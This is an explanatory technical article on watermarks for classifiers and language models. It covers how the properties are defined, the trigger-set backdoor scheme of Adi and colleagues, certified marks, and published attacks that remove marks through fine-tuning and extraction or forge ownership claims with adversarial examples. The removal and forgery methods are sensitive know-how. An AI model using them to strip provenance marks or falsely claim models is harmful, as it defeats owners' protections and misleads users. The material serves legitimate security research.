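# Undetectability, unremovability and uniqueness of watermarks in classifiers and language models

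## The three properties and how they are defined

In machine learning, a watermark is a hidden mark that shows where a model or a piece of text came from. Whoever places the mark holds a key, which is needed to check for it. The name comes from papermaking. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, dates the practice to the early thirteenth century, when papermakers fixed wire patterns to their moulds so that each sheet carried the sign of its mill.

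One use of a watermark is to trace a copied model. Training a large neural network takes expertise, data and computing power, so companies sell trained networks. A buyer can easily copy one and pass it on. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) proposes embedding a watermark in the model itself, so that the vendor can show that a network offered elsewhere is its own.

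The other use is to recognise text written by a machine. A teacher may want to know who wrote an essay. A developer collecting web pages to train a new model may want to leave out the old model's output. Detectors that look for stylistic differences between human and machine writing work less well as models improve, and OpenAI withdrew its own because of low accuracy.

### Classifiers and language models

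A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, it may label a photograph "dog" or "no dog". Adi and colleagues treat the labelling as deterministic, meaning that the same photograph always gets the same label.

A large language model (LLM) writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens and splits "watermarking" into "water", "mark" and "ing". The model uses the prompt and the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software called the sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This repeats until the sampler draws a special end token. Because the draws are random, the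 same prompt can produce many different texts.

A text watermark depends on the randomness in how a model generates text. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a user asking for the text of the Gettysburg Address. A correct answer has only one wording, so it can't carry a watermark, and a detector that flagged it would also flag anyone who quotes the speech. Detection guarantees therefore cover only text with enough entropy, meaning text that took enough random choices to produce.

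A mark can sit in one of three places:

- in the model's behaviour on secret inputs, known as a trigger set, to which a marked classifier gives chosen and usually wrong labels
- in the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network
- in the sampling of the text, where the weights stay as they were and the sampler makes its random choices follow a hidden pattern.

The suitable place for a watermark depends on who has access to what. Someone with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while someone with white-box access has the weights and the code. The thief of a classifier has white-box access to the copy, but the owner often has only black-box access to the suspect copy, which is why secret inputs are useful. For openly released language models, the attacker's access is decisive. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and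 colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone who runs such a model can rewrite the sampler and get the unmarked model back with no loss of quality.

Access also varies in finer ways. An attacker may have a few marked texts or may be able to request as many as they like. They may also be able to submit texts to the detector, which reveals more information if it returns a score than if it returns only yes or no.

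### Three algorithms

Nearly all watermarking schemes consist of the same three algorithms:

- **Make a key.** The algorithm takes a number called the security parameter, written λ, which sets the length of the key, and draws a key at random.
- **Embed.** For a classifier, the algorithm takes a model and the key and returns a marked model. For an LLM with the mark in its sampling, it takes a prompt and the key and returns a marked text.
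- **Detect.** The algorithm takes the key and a suspect model or text, and answers yes or no.

Adi and colleagues call the algorithms for key generation, marking and verification KeyGen, Mark and Verify. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) uses Gen, Wat and Ver. Some schemes use one secret key for everything. Others have a separate verification key, which the owner can publish so that anyone, including an attacker, can run the check. Some schemes also hide a short message, such as a user's account number, instead of giving only a yes or no.

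Security analyses usually assume that the attacker knows all three algorithms and lacks only the secret key. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) observe in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* that a text watermark cannot be both hidden and detectable without some secret, because otherwise anybody could run the detector.

### Security as a game

Cryptographers define a security property as a game between two parties. The challenger runs the scheme honestly. The adversary is any algorithm at all, within stated limits, that tries to defeat it. The rules fix what the adversary gets to see and what counts as a win. In their work on open-source models, Christ and colleagues set out the game for removing a mark in four steps:

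1. The challenger makes a secret key.
2. The challenger picks some original content, such as the weights of a model, and marks it.
3. The adversary receives the marked content and returns an altered version.
4. The adversary wins if the detector finds no mark in the altered version and the loss of quality is within a set limit.

The mark is unremovable if every permitted adversary has only a negligible chance of winning.

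Without the quality condition in step 4, an adversary could win by returning noise. Adi and colleagues similarly require that an altered classifier be about as accurate as the original.

A second loophole is that an adversary with enough data and computing power can ignore the marked model and train an accurate new one that never carried the mark. No scheme can prevent this, so the definition has to restrict the adversary. Adi and colleagues limit its running time, and mention limiting its access to correctly labelled examples as an alternative. For open-source models, Christ and colleagues limit what it knows about high-quality text. Readers need to know which limit applies to interpret a claim that a mark is "unremovable".

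### Efficient, negligible and indistinguishable

Three terms recur in the rules of these games, and all three are technical.

An *efficient* algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Trying every key of λ bits is not efficient, because it takes up to 2^λ attempts, which grows faster than any power of λ. In the textbook chapter *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations*, Rosulek acknowledges that this definition doesn't perfectly match the everyday meaning of "efficient", since it includes an algorithm that takes n^1000 steps on an input of length n, which no one could run. Cryptographers keep the definition because repeating an efficient process a polynomial number of times gives another efficient process.

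A probability f(λ) is *negligible* if p(λ)·f(λ) tends to 0 as λ grows, for every polynomial p. For example, 1/2^λ is negligible, but 1/λ^5 is not, because multiplying it by λ^6 gives λ, which grows without bound. An attack with a negligible chance of success therefore still has a negligible chance after any polynomial number of attempts. Rosulek compares a probability of 2^-40 to getting a royal flush in two consecutive poker games. The definition only describes what happens as λ grows, so anyone deploying a scheme still has to calculate the actual probability for the key length they use.

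Two distributions are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient algorithm can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. This is also defined by a game. The challenger flips a fair coin to choose one of the distributions and draws a sample from it, and the adversary, called a distinguisher, guesses which distribution the sample came from. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) defines the distinguisher's advantage as the amount by which its chance of being right exceeds 1/2, the chance of a blind guess being right.

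**Example – a distinguisher's advantage**

Suppose an unmarked model begins 50% of its replies with "The", and a watermark raises this to 60%. A distinguisher receives one reply and labels it "marked" if it begins with "The". It is right for 60% of marked replies and 50% of unmarked ones, or 55% overall, so its advantage is 0.05. If it receives 100 independent replies from the same source and labels the source "marked" when at least 55 begin with "The", it is right about 84% of the time and its advantage is about 0.34.

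Others, including Rosulek, measure the difference in how often the distinguisher answers "marked" in each case. This gives 0.10 for the single reply, twice the first figure, so it is worth checking which convention a paper uses.

Two distributions can differ and still be indistinguishable in this sense. Rosulek describes a program that draws a fresh secret string of λ bits at each call and returns whether the caller guessed it. A second program always returns "wrong". A caller who makes q attempts can tell the two apart with an advantage, on Rosulek's measure, of at most q/2^λ. With λ at 128 and about a billion attempts, this bound is roughly 2^-98.

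### Undetectability, unremovability and uniqueness

A watermark is *undetectable* if no efficient party without the key can notice it. Such a party examines different things in different systems, and this is where the literature is easiest to misread.

For a classifier, Głuch and colleagues define undetectability as a property of the test queries. The owner of a stolen model sends secret inputs to the suspect, and those inputs must look like ordinary ones, because a suspect who could pick them out could treat them differently. For an LLM, undetectability is a property of the outputs. A user cannot tell the marked model from the original, even if they can send any prompts and choose each one based on earlier replies.

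If an LLM's watermarked outputs are undetectable, the watermark cannot noticeably lower their quality by any test that an efficient algorithm can run, because the same test would distinguish them from unwatermarked outputs. Undetectable queries give no such assurance about a classifier's labels, so Głuch and colleagues require accuracy as a separate condition.

A watermark is *unremovable* if no adversary within the stated limits can erase it while keeping the model or text good. For a classifier, the adversary alters the model. For a watermark embedded in an LLM's sampling, the adversary alters a text, and the usual guarantee is a weaker property called robustness, which means the detector still finds the watermark after a bounded amount of editing, such as replacing a certain share of the tokens. Completeness is weaker still and guarantees detection only for unaltered output with enough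 entropy.

A watermark is *unique* if the check does not succeed on models or texts made independently of the marked one. For example, someone who trains their own classifier for the same task should not be accused of stealing the marked one. Adi and colleagues also require that nobody can prepare a key in advance and use it to claim models they have never seen.

For text, uniqueness is defined as *soundness*, which means that any text fixed independently of the key has a negligible probability of being flagged. This probability is taken over the random choice of key, so the guarantee needs no assumption about how people write. Christ and colleagues consider this crucial in their work on undetectable watermarks, because style-based detectors have already led to false accusations against students, more often against non-native writers of English.

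Soundness covers only content that is independent of the key. Lin and colleagues note that what an attacker writes is no longer independent once they have read marked outputs or tried texts on the detector. Such an attacker might write something harmful that passes the check, to frame the model's owner. Honest users can also fall outside the guarantee, for instance by heavily rewriting a model's draft. *Unforgeability* is the stronger requirement that even someone who has seen marked outputs cannot make new content that passes.

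Definitions of unforgeability differ on what text counts as new. Zhao and colleagues count any text that the model did not produce word for word. Under this definition, one detector cannot be both unforgeable and robust, because a robust detector should accept lightly edited text, so they propose a separate algorithm for each property. Lin and colleagues count only text that is far from everything the attacker saw the model produce, which makes the two properties compatible. For classifiers, Adi and colleagues use "unforgeability" to mean that an adversary who knows the verification key, but not the secret marking key, cannot convince a third party that they own the model.

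### Four kinds of support

Authors may support a claim about any of these properties with a proof or with an experiment, and proofs differ in what they assume.

Some proofs need no computational assumption, so they hold even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. According to Lin and colleagues, existing text schemes typically achieve soundness against this adversary. Zhao and colleagues note that text watermarks cannot be undetectable to such an adversary, because an observer with unlimited time could in principle find any mark that the key can reveal.

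Other proofs assume that some problem is hard. Christ and colleagues base their undetectable text watermark on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. They use a reduction, showing that any efficient algorithm that could detect the mark would also break the one-way function. Cryptographers commonly assume that one-way functions exist, but this is unproved, and individual candidates can fail. Rosulek notes that factoring large integers has no known efficient algorithm on ordinary computers but does have one on quantum computers.

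A proof may also assume something about the adversary or the model. To prove that a mark in an open-source model is unremovable, Christ and colleagues assume that the attacker's uncertainty about the original model follows a bell curve centred on the marked one. An attacker with an earlier, unmarked copy would know far more, and the theorem would not apply to them. Whether real attackers fit the assumption is an empirical question. The entropy condition on text is also an assumption, but it is easier to check because the model's owner can compute the probabilities.

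The remaining support is experiments against known attacks. Zhao and colleagues report that researchers mainly evaluate robustness this way. The attacks they list include small edits, such as swapping in synonyms, and paraphrasing by a second, unmarked model. In another, the user asks the model to put an emoji between words and then deletes the emojis. A good result applies only to the attacks, models and prompts tested, and a new attack can overturn it. Experiments are still worth running where a proof exists, because they measure detection rates at realistic text lengths and can reveal practical effects, such as small random variations in hardware, that make a mark slightly harder to detect than the theory predicts.

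## An image classifier marked with secret trigger images

Adi and colleagues support their watermark for classifiers with a theorem and experiments. The watermark is a backdoor, which the owner creates by training the model to give chosen wrong labels on a few secret inputs. Researchers first studied backdoors as an attack, in which someone who trains a model for a customer hides one in it. Adi and colleagues use them to protect the owner instead. Large networks have enough spare capacity to memorise these odd cases without losing accuracy on ordinary ones. If a suspect model labels 100 unusual images in the same arbitrary way as the owner's model, it is probably a copy.

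### Keys, commitments and the three algorithms

The trigger set in the 2018 experiments contained 100 abstract images, each with a randomly chosen class label. One of them was labeled "automobile".

The owner will later need to show that they chose these images before any dispute began, but publishing them would help a thief. The owner can instead publish a commitment, which they compute from a secret value and a random string. The commitment is *hiding*, because nobody can learn the value from it, and *binding*, because the owner cannot later make it match a different value.

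The three algorithms work as follows:

- **KeyGen** picks n trigger images with wrong labels and makes a separate commitment to each image and each label, 2n in all. The secret marking key contains the images, the labels and the random strings that open the commitments. The public verification key contains only the commitments.
- **Mark** trains the model to give the chosen labels on the triggers and correct labels elsewhere. It can start from a finished model or train a new one from scratch.
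- **Verify** takes both keys and the suspect model. It checks that the chosen labels really are wrong, that the images and labels match the published commitments, and that the suspect gives the chosen label on all but a small share ε of the triggers. The same ε is the error rate that the owner accepts on ordinary inputs.

Without the check for wrong labels, someone could commit to ordinary photographs with correct labels and falsely claim any good classifier as their own. The check needs a person or some other source of correct labels.

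Whoever runs Verify sees the trigger images and could use them to retrain the model and erase the mark. Adi and colleagues therefore call the scheme privately verifiable, and consider this good enough when an honest judge settles the dispute. For public verification, they sketch a zero-knowledge proof. The owner commits to 4n triggers, then opens a random subset of about half, chosen by the verifier. The proof would convince the verifier without revealing the remaining triggers. Each correctly labelled image that a dishonest owner includes has a 1/2 chance of being opened, so 20 of them would all escape detection about once in a million attempts. They left a practical version of this proof as an open problem.

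### Theorem 1 and its assumption

Besides unremovability and unforgeability, Adi and colleagues require the scheme to be *functionality-preserving*, meaning that the mark barely changes the model's accuracy. Their fourth property, *non-trivial ownership*, requires that nobody can claim an unseen model with a key prepared in advance. In their unremovability game, the attacker has the marked model, the verification key and a source of correct labels.

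Undetectability is not one of the four. An abstract image looks nothing like the photographs a classifier normally receives, so a suspect who screens incoming queries might well notice it.

Theorem 1 states that the scheme has all four properties if a secure commitment scheme and a "strong backdoor" exist and the number of possible ordinary inputs grows faster than any polynomial in n. A backdoor is strong if it is persistent and two randomly drawn trigger sets almost never overlap.

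Persistence is the important condition. Suppose an algorithm takes the marked model and, in time t, returns an accurate model without the backdoor. Persistence requires that the same algorithm could also produce an accurate model in time t from any other starting model, however bad. An attacker who has the marked model therefore can't remove the backdoor and keep the model accurate any faster than they could train an accurate model from scratch.

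The proof establishes each property separately. Accuracy is the simplest to prove, because the marked model errs on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs plus the n triggers, and n is tiny compared with the number of possible inputs.

The proof of unforgeability is a reduction. A forger has to open the owner's commitments without knowing their contents. The reduction places an outside commitment among the owner's for the forger to open. Because the commitment hides its value, the forger will almost certainly open it to a value other than the original, which the binding property rules out.

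The argument for unremovability has two stages:

1. The authors replace the commitments in the verification key, one by one, with commitments to unrelated triggers. The attacker cannot see the difference, so its success rate hardly changes. At the end it is removing the mark with no information about the triggers.
2. By persistence, this attacker could also build an accurate model from any starting point in the same time. The authors assume that nobody can do this much faster than by ordinary training, so the attacker cannot exist.

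The first stage proves that publishing the verification key does not help a thief. The second stage relies on persistence, which Adi and colleagues include in the definition of a strong backdoor without proving that any neural network has it. Theorem 1 therefore replaces the question of whether the watermark is removable with the question of whether real networks can hold persistent backdoors.

As written, the unremovability game allows any polynomial-time attacker, including one who trains a new model from scratch. The proof only covers attackers who take much less time than that training would.

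### The experiments of 2018

Adi and colleagues tested their marks on an 18-layer network, using standard collections of labelled photographs, including CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and CIFAR-100, which has 100. They added the mark either while training a model from scratch or by training a finished model further.

| Model | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-10 triggers matched | CIFAR-100 test accuracy | CIFAR-100 triggers matched |
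|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 93.42% | 7% | 74.01% | 1% |
| Marked from scratch | 93.81% | 100% | 73.67% | 100% |
| Marked after training | 93.65% | 100% | 73.62% | 100% |

The mark lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, and on CIFAR-10 the marked models scored slightly higher than the unmarked ones. On ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training images, accuracy was 66.64% without the mark and 66.51% with it.

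To test removal, the authors fine-tuned the marked models, meaning that they trained them further on correctly labelled images. They allowed the attacker as many images and as much training as the owner had used. There were four tests:

- adjust only the last layer
- adjust all layers
- reset the last layer to random values and retrain only that layer
- reset the last layer and retrain the whole network.

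Marks added while training from scratch kept roughly the same trigger accuracy in all four tests. Marks added after training were weaker, especially on CIFAR-100, where the last test sharply reduced trigger accuracy. The later experiments therefore used models marked from scratch.

They also retrained marked models for a different task. After retraining on STL-10, another photograph collection, the CIFAR-10 model still matched 72% of its triggers and the CIFAR-100 model 62%. An ImageNet model retrained on CIFAR-10 matched only 24%, although guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. For these checks, they kept each model's original output layer, which a thief would have no reason to preserve.

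They also simulated a thief adding a second trigger set to a marked model. The original mark survived, and fine-tuning weakened the second mark much more than the original.

These results are evidence that such marks survive ordinary reuse of a model. They are weaker evidence that the marks would survive deliberate attempts to remove them, because none of the tests used a method designed to remove backdoors.

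### How unlikely is a chance match?

Uniqueness has firmer support, at least against coincidence.

**Example – matching 90 of 100 triggers by luck**

A classifier has 10 classes. Its owner draws a random label for each of 100 triggers, and a judge requires at least 90 matches. An independent model matches each trigger with probability 1/10, so it should match about 10. The probability of exactly 90 matches is

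C(100, 90) × 0.1^90 × 0.9^10 ≈ (1.73 × 10^13) × 10^-90 × 0.349 ≈ 6 × 10^-78.

Here C(100, 90) is the number of ways to choose which 90 triggers match. The chance of 91 or more matches adds about 1% to this figure, so the total is still about 6 in 10^78.

Adi and colleagues assume that a model labels meaningless images at random, which is unrealistic. Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChainMarks*, fed 10 million random inputs to a CIFAR-10 model, which assigned 99.6% of them to one class and none to five others. The false-alarm calculation still holds if the *owner* draws the labels at random and independently of the suspect model, as Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*. With 10 classes, each label then has a 1/10 chance of matching the model's answer, whatever that answer is. Poursiami and colleagues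 checked this with 36,000 false keys per dataset. For 10 classes and a threshold of 11 matches out of 50, the predicted false-alarm rate is 0.94%, and they observed 0.93% on one dataset and 0.97% on another.

Low thresholds need more care. Choi and colleagues consider 14 matches out of 100 sufficient for their CIFAR-10 model, but their estimate assumes the owner's labels are spread evenly over the classes. If the labels are instead chosen at random, an independent model reaches 14 matches about 12% of the time. This could happen if the model assigns nearly all noise to one class and 14 or more of the labels are that class. A threshold of 21 would bring the chance below one in a thousand.

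### False ownership claims

This arithmetic doesn't apply if someone chooses the triggers after seeing the model. Every classifier makes mistakes, so anyone who can query one can collect 100 images it misclassifies, present them with its wrong labels as a trigger set, and get a 100% match.

A dated commitment addresses this. Adi and colleagues say that the owner must publish the verification key before using it, for example on a time-stamped bulletin board such as a blockchain. Liu, Zhang and colleagues explain in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) how a judge would use the dates. The true owner commits to the model before releasing it. A forger who needs to study the model first can only get a later date, so the judge accepts the earlier claim.

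However, a dishonest accuser can also prepare triggers before the victim's model exists. The accuser uses adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong label. Adversarial examples made for one model often mislead others trained for the same task. If the accuser commits to such images in advance, a competitor's independent model released later will tend to make the expected mistakes. The claim then passes every check in Verify, because the labels are wrong and the commitments are genuine and predate the model.

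Liu and colleagues tested five ownership schemes in this way, including the one by Adi and colleagues. In realistic configurations, their false claims succeeded against all five, on models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and on the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service. The accuser needed data similar to the victim's but no access to the victim's model. A stricter threshold makes false claims harder, but it also lets more altered copies of stolen models go undetected.

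This result exposes a weak step in the proof of non-trivial ownership. The proof assumes that a model with error rate ε misclassifies at most a fraction ε of any ordinary images the accuser selects. But an error rate describes typical images, and the accuser can look for atypical ones.

Fingerprints, which identify a model by behaviour it already has, have the same problem. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes how a developer can register a fingerprint early and then use it to falsely claim models that other people register later. Even a simple, well-known way of making adversarial examples was enough to make these false claims.

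One remedy is to take the choice of images away from the accuser. Verify never asks how the owner picked the triggers. Choi and colleagues generate them by applying a one-way hash function repeatedly to a secret key, and take the labels from the owner's digital signature. An accuser can adjust an image until models misread it, or can produce an image that fits the chain, but has no efficient way to do both. In their tests this defeated forged triggers, while the 2018 scheme and three others failed. It still allows an accuser to try many keys, so the threshold has to be high enough to make guessing hopeless. (Forged text raises a related problem, covered in the section on signed text watermarks.)

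### Removal without the triggers

Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) directly challenged unremovability in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*. They removed three kinds of backdoor mark, including one that uses abstract images, without using the trigger set, the owner's training data or any correct labels.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the share of abstract-image triggers matched fell from nearly 100% to 8.6%, no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10 it fell to 20%. Across the three kinds of mark, test accuracy dropped by at most 0.3% on MNIST and 3.7% on CIFAR-10. With access to the weights and more time, the attackers reduced these losses to about 0.1% and 1%.

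A model that matches 20 of the 100 triggers fails the rule in Verify, which requires nearly all of them, so by that rule the watermark has been removed. But 20 matches is still statistically suspicious, because an independent model would match at least that many only about once in 500 cases.

Shafieinejad and colleagues also dispute persistence itself, which they read as an unproven claim. This criticism is only partly fair, because Adi and colleagues state persistence as a condition, and Theorem 1 holds when that condition is met. The experiments are a stronger objection. The attack gets its accuracy from the marked model, so it would return a bad model if it started from one. Persistence requires that no such attack exist. On this evidence, the tested networks do not have the strong backdoors that the theorem needs.

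The attacks may not contradict the theorem, which excludes only attackers who are "a lot" faster than training. Without access to the weights, removing the abstract-image mark on CIFAR-10 took 158 minutes, against 112 minutes to train the marked model. With access, the attackers reached the same accuracy in 33 minutes, about 30% of the training time, and it is unclear whether that is fast enough to count. This hardly matters to an owner, because collecting and labelling data is a large part of the cost of a model, and the attack avoids it.

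The same study suggests that someone who has the weights may be able to detect the mark. On MNIST, a small classifier learned to tell marked networks from unmarked ones without error. The test covered marks made with logos and noise patterns, but not abstract images.

A year later, *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) reached similar results with a fifth of the original training data. Accuracy on the trigger images fell from almost 100% to below 20%, while ordinary accuracy fell by an average of 0.3% on MNIST and 1.7% on CIFAR-10.

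### Can a backdoor be made to last?

Research on backdoors as attacks suggests what makes them last. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) reports on a model for German traffic signs that was fine-tuned on Belgian ones. A backdoor learned from mislabelled examples, which is how trigger sets work, faded slowly. One written directly into the weights disappeared after a single pass through the new data, while one built into the network's structure remained.

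*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that any neural network can be rebuilt, at a similar size, so that gradient descent never changes it. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce error. In the rebuilt network every step has size zero, so fine-tuning by gradient descent could not remove a backdoor. The proof covers only that network's weights, and a thief could still train a different network to imitate it.

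Imitation of this kind, known as model extraction, is the main difficulty for trigger-based marks today. The thief sends ordinary inputs to the marked model and trains a new model on its answers. Poursiami and colleagues tested 50 triggers in the style of Adi and colleagues on four tasks, using ordinary neural networks and a simpler family of classifiers that represents data as very long vectors. The neural networks still had 49.7 to 50 matches on average after continued training, but the extracted copies had only 3 to 8, about what guessing would give. The extracted neural networks were 0.9 to 4.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals.

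Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepTracer* that abstract images activate different parts of a network from ordinary photographs, so a thief who queries the model only with ordinary photographs copies the useful parts without the mark. Their own triggers combine pictures from four of the model's normal classes, so that a copy learns the mark along with the task. In one extraction test on CIFAR-10, where the thief saw only the model's final labels, the abstract-image mark scored 25% on the copy and theirs scored 75%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 1% and 100%.

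To achieve this gain, Yang and colleagues give every trigger the same target label, and keep the triggers that work best on trial copies and fail on an unmarked model. The labels are no longer random, so the 6 in 10^78 calculation does not apply. Uniqueness instead depends on tests of unmarked models, which matched none of the final triggers, and on a 20% threshold they chose after similar tests.

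Other recent schemes focus on thieves who alter the weights. In *SEW*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that many removal methods search for inputs similar enough to the secret triggers to set off the mark. SEW therefore trains the model to respond to the exact trigger pattern and to label near misses correctly. The resulting marks resisted six removal attacks. The researchers did not test extraction, arguing that a thief with enough data and computing power for it would more likely build their own model. They also accept earlier findings that no known scheme stops every attack.

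Choi and colleagues report that their hash-chain triggers withstood 15 of 16 removal attacks. The exception was transfer learning, where the thief starts from a model trained for another task. They state that no existing technique is robust against transfer learning or distillation, which trains a new model on an old one's outputs.

Results for the 2018 scheme also vary between studies. Choi and colleagues found that its mark survived extraction by retraining, while Poursiami and colleagues found no trace of similar triggers afterwards. The two groups used different data, triggers and thresholds, and Choi and colleagues gave the thief the full training set. A report that a mark survived therefore means little without these details.

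None of these schemes from 2025 and 2026 has a proof that its mark will persist. Qiu and colleagues, Choi and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues support their claims about removal with experiments against known attacks. Narrower claims have been proved. For example, certified marks provably survive as long as the thief changes the weights by no more than a fixed amount.

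## A classifier mark certified against small weight changes

Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, gave the first certificate for a trigger-set mark against small changes to the weights. If a thief changes the weights by less than a stated distance, the share of triggers that the model matches stays above a minimum that the owner can calculate before releasing the model.

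### Randomized smoothing

Researchers first used randomized smoothing to protect classifiers against adversarial examples. In the usual version, as *IPCert* (Jiang, Fang and Gong, 2023) describes it, the classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and the most common label becomes the prediction. The noise is Gaussian, so each pixel changes by an amount drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ.

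A small change to the image hardly affects this vote, because it shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. For example, suppose 90% of the original copies get the label "dog" and an attacker shifts the image by half of σ. At least 78% of the new copies will still get the label "dog", whatever the classifier.

A model thief alters the weights, not the trigger images, so Bansal and colleagues add the noise to the weights. (Some marks for open language models also add Gaussian noise to the weights, but there the noise is the mark.) To check a suspect model, a judge makes many noisy copies of it, measures the share of triggers that each copy matches, and takes the median. This requires the model's weights. With only query access, the judge can run only the ordinary trigger check, which the certificate does not cover.

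Noise would also disrupt an ordinary marked model's responses to its triggers. The owner therefore adds noise to the weights while training the model on the triggers. The noise rises through 20 levels to σ = 1, and the owner averages over 100 random draws at each level.

### The certificate

Let θ be the model's weights, f(θ) the share of triggers it matches, and G the random noise. Let h_p(θ) be the score at percentile p among the noisy copies f(θ + G), so that the judge's median is h_50%. The certificate states that

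h_50%(θ + δ) ≥ h_p(θ), where p = Φ(−ε/σ),

for every change δ shorter than ε. Length here means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. The left side is the score of the thief's altered model. The right side depends only on the owner's model, so the owner can estimate it in advance.

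The proof has three steps:

1. Call a set of weights "bad" if it scores below the floor h_p(θ). By the definition of a percentile, a noisy copy of the owner's model is bad with probability at most p.
2. Shifting the centre of a Gaussian cloud by ε can raise the probability of being bad to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.
3. With p = Φ(−ε/σ), this limit is Φ(0), which is 1/2. At most half of the noisy copies of the thief's model are bad, so their median is at least the floor.

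The argument holds however the thief finds the change, even if they know every trigger and have unlimited computing power. The certificate relies on no unproved assumption like the persistence in Theorem 1 of Adi and colleagues, because it limits how far the thief moves the weights rather than how long they compute.

The owner has to estimate the percentile by sampling. Bansal and colleagues draw 10,000 noisy copies and choose a rank slightly below the exact one to allow for sampling error, so the floor holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

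**Example – a thief who moves the weights by less than 1**

An owner marks a CIFAR-10 model with σ = 1, using photographs with text printed over them as triggers. For ε = 1, p = Φ(−1), or about 16%. The owner sorts the 10,000 scores and takes one just below the 1,587th lowest. That score is 51%, so any model less than 1 away from the original will match at least 51% of the triggers in the judge's check.

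The table gives the floors for this kind of trigger.

| Distance ε | Percentile p | Floor on CIFAR-10 | Floor on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 34% | 100% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 100% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 21% | 93% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 51% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 12% | 5% | 0% |

A floor of 5% is useless as evidence, because guessing among 10 classes would give about 10%. More noise extends the certificate to larger distances. With σ = 1.2, the CIFAR-10 floor is 98% at a distance of 1 and 74% at 1.2. But accuracy on ordinary photographs falls from 89.3% without the certified mark to 86.0% with σ = 1 and 84.2% with σ = 1.2. The marks of Adi and colleagues lower accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points.

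### How far is a distance of 1?

The network in these experiments, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights. A total distance of 1, spread evenly, changes each weight by about 0.0003.

Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights much further. Bansal and colleagues found that one pass through the thief's data moved the CIFAR-10 weights by 2.85 at a low learning rate and by 19.9 at a rate ten times higher. In both cases the weights leave the certified region within half a pass. In *IPCert*, 50 passes moved the weights of trigger-marked models by 15.8 to 18.2.

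Bansal and colleagues argue that a radius of about 1 is still substantial. When they searched for the most damaging weight changes, a distance of 1.8 was enough to reduce CIFAR-10 accuracy to 8.4%, no better than guessing, so a larger certificate would cover worthless models. But a thief can change the weights in a direction that preserves accuracy. The fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model in *IPCert* had moved by 15.8 and was still 92% accurate. A certificate small enough to exclude worthless models therefore does not cover the copies a thief would typically make.

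An attacker who knows the triggers can erase a mark with a much smaller weight change than fine-tuning makes. Jiang, Fang and Gong used the trigger images to search for small changes that would erase an ordinary trigger-set mark. On CIFAR-10, moving the weights a distance of 2 reduced the matches to almost zero and kept the model accurate. Fine-tuning moved the weights about eight times as far and still left 61% of the triggers matched, so the direction of a change can matter much more than its length. Bansal and colleagues' certificate does not extend to a distance of 2, so it rules out only shorter versions of this attack.

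Distance is also a poor measure because very different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input x by a weight of 3, replaces any negative result with zero, and then multiplies by a second weight of 2. For positive x the output is 6x. Changing the two weights to 30 and 0.2 gives the same output for every x, but moves the weights by about 27. Swapping two neurons, with all their connections, can also move the weights far without changing any output.

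Reordering neurons does not affect the judge's check, because every weight receives the same amount of noise. Rescaling can affect it, because noise of a fixed size disrupts weights more when the thief has made them smaller. The certificate does not cover rescaling that moves the weights a distance of more than ε.

The certificate also gives no protection if a thief distils the marked model into a new network. The new network's weights start from values unrelated to the original's, and if its structure is different, the distance between the two sets of weights is undefined. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their mark does not resist distillation from scratch.

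### Removal tests beyond the certified distance

Bansal and colleagues also ran removal attacks that go beyond the certified distance, so these results are empirical. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 triggers matched after 50 passes. In these tests, distillation starts from the stolen weights and trains them further on labels the marked model gives.

| Attack | Ordinary mark, plain check | Noise-trained mark, plain check | Noise-trained mark, median check |
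|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 14% | 11% | 100% |
| Distillation | 30% | 81% | 100% |
| Distillation with a penalty on the weights | 8% | 27% | 0% |

Training with noise did not help the plain check detect the mark after fine-tuning. The median check did much better, but distillation with an added penalty still removed the mark completely, as did fine-tuning at the higher learning rate on CIFAR-100.

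In 11 further attacks, each limited to one hour, the median check failed within 34 seconds when the thief reset the last layer and retrained. The plain check still matched 56% of the triggers when the thief retrained all layers, and 100% when the thief retrained only the last. Fine-tuning all layers instead reduced the plain check to 15% but left the median check at 96%. No single attack defeated both checks, so an owner with access to the weights should run both. The tests did not cover a thief who combines attacks.

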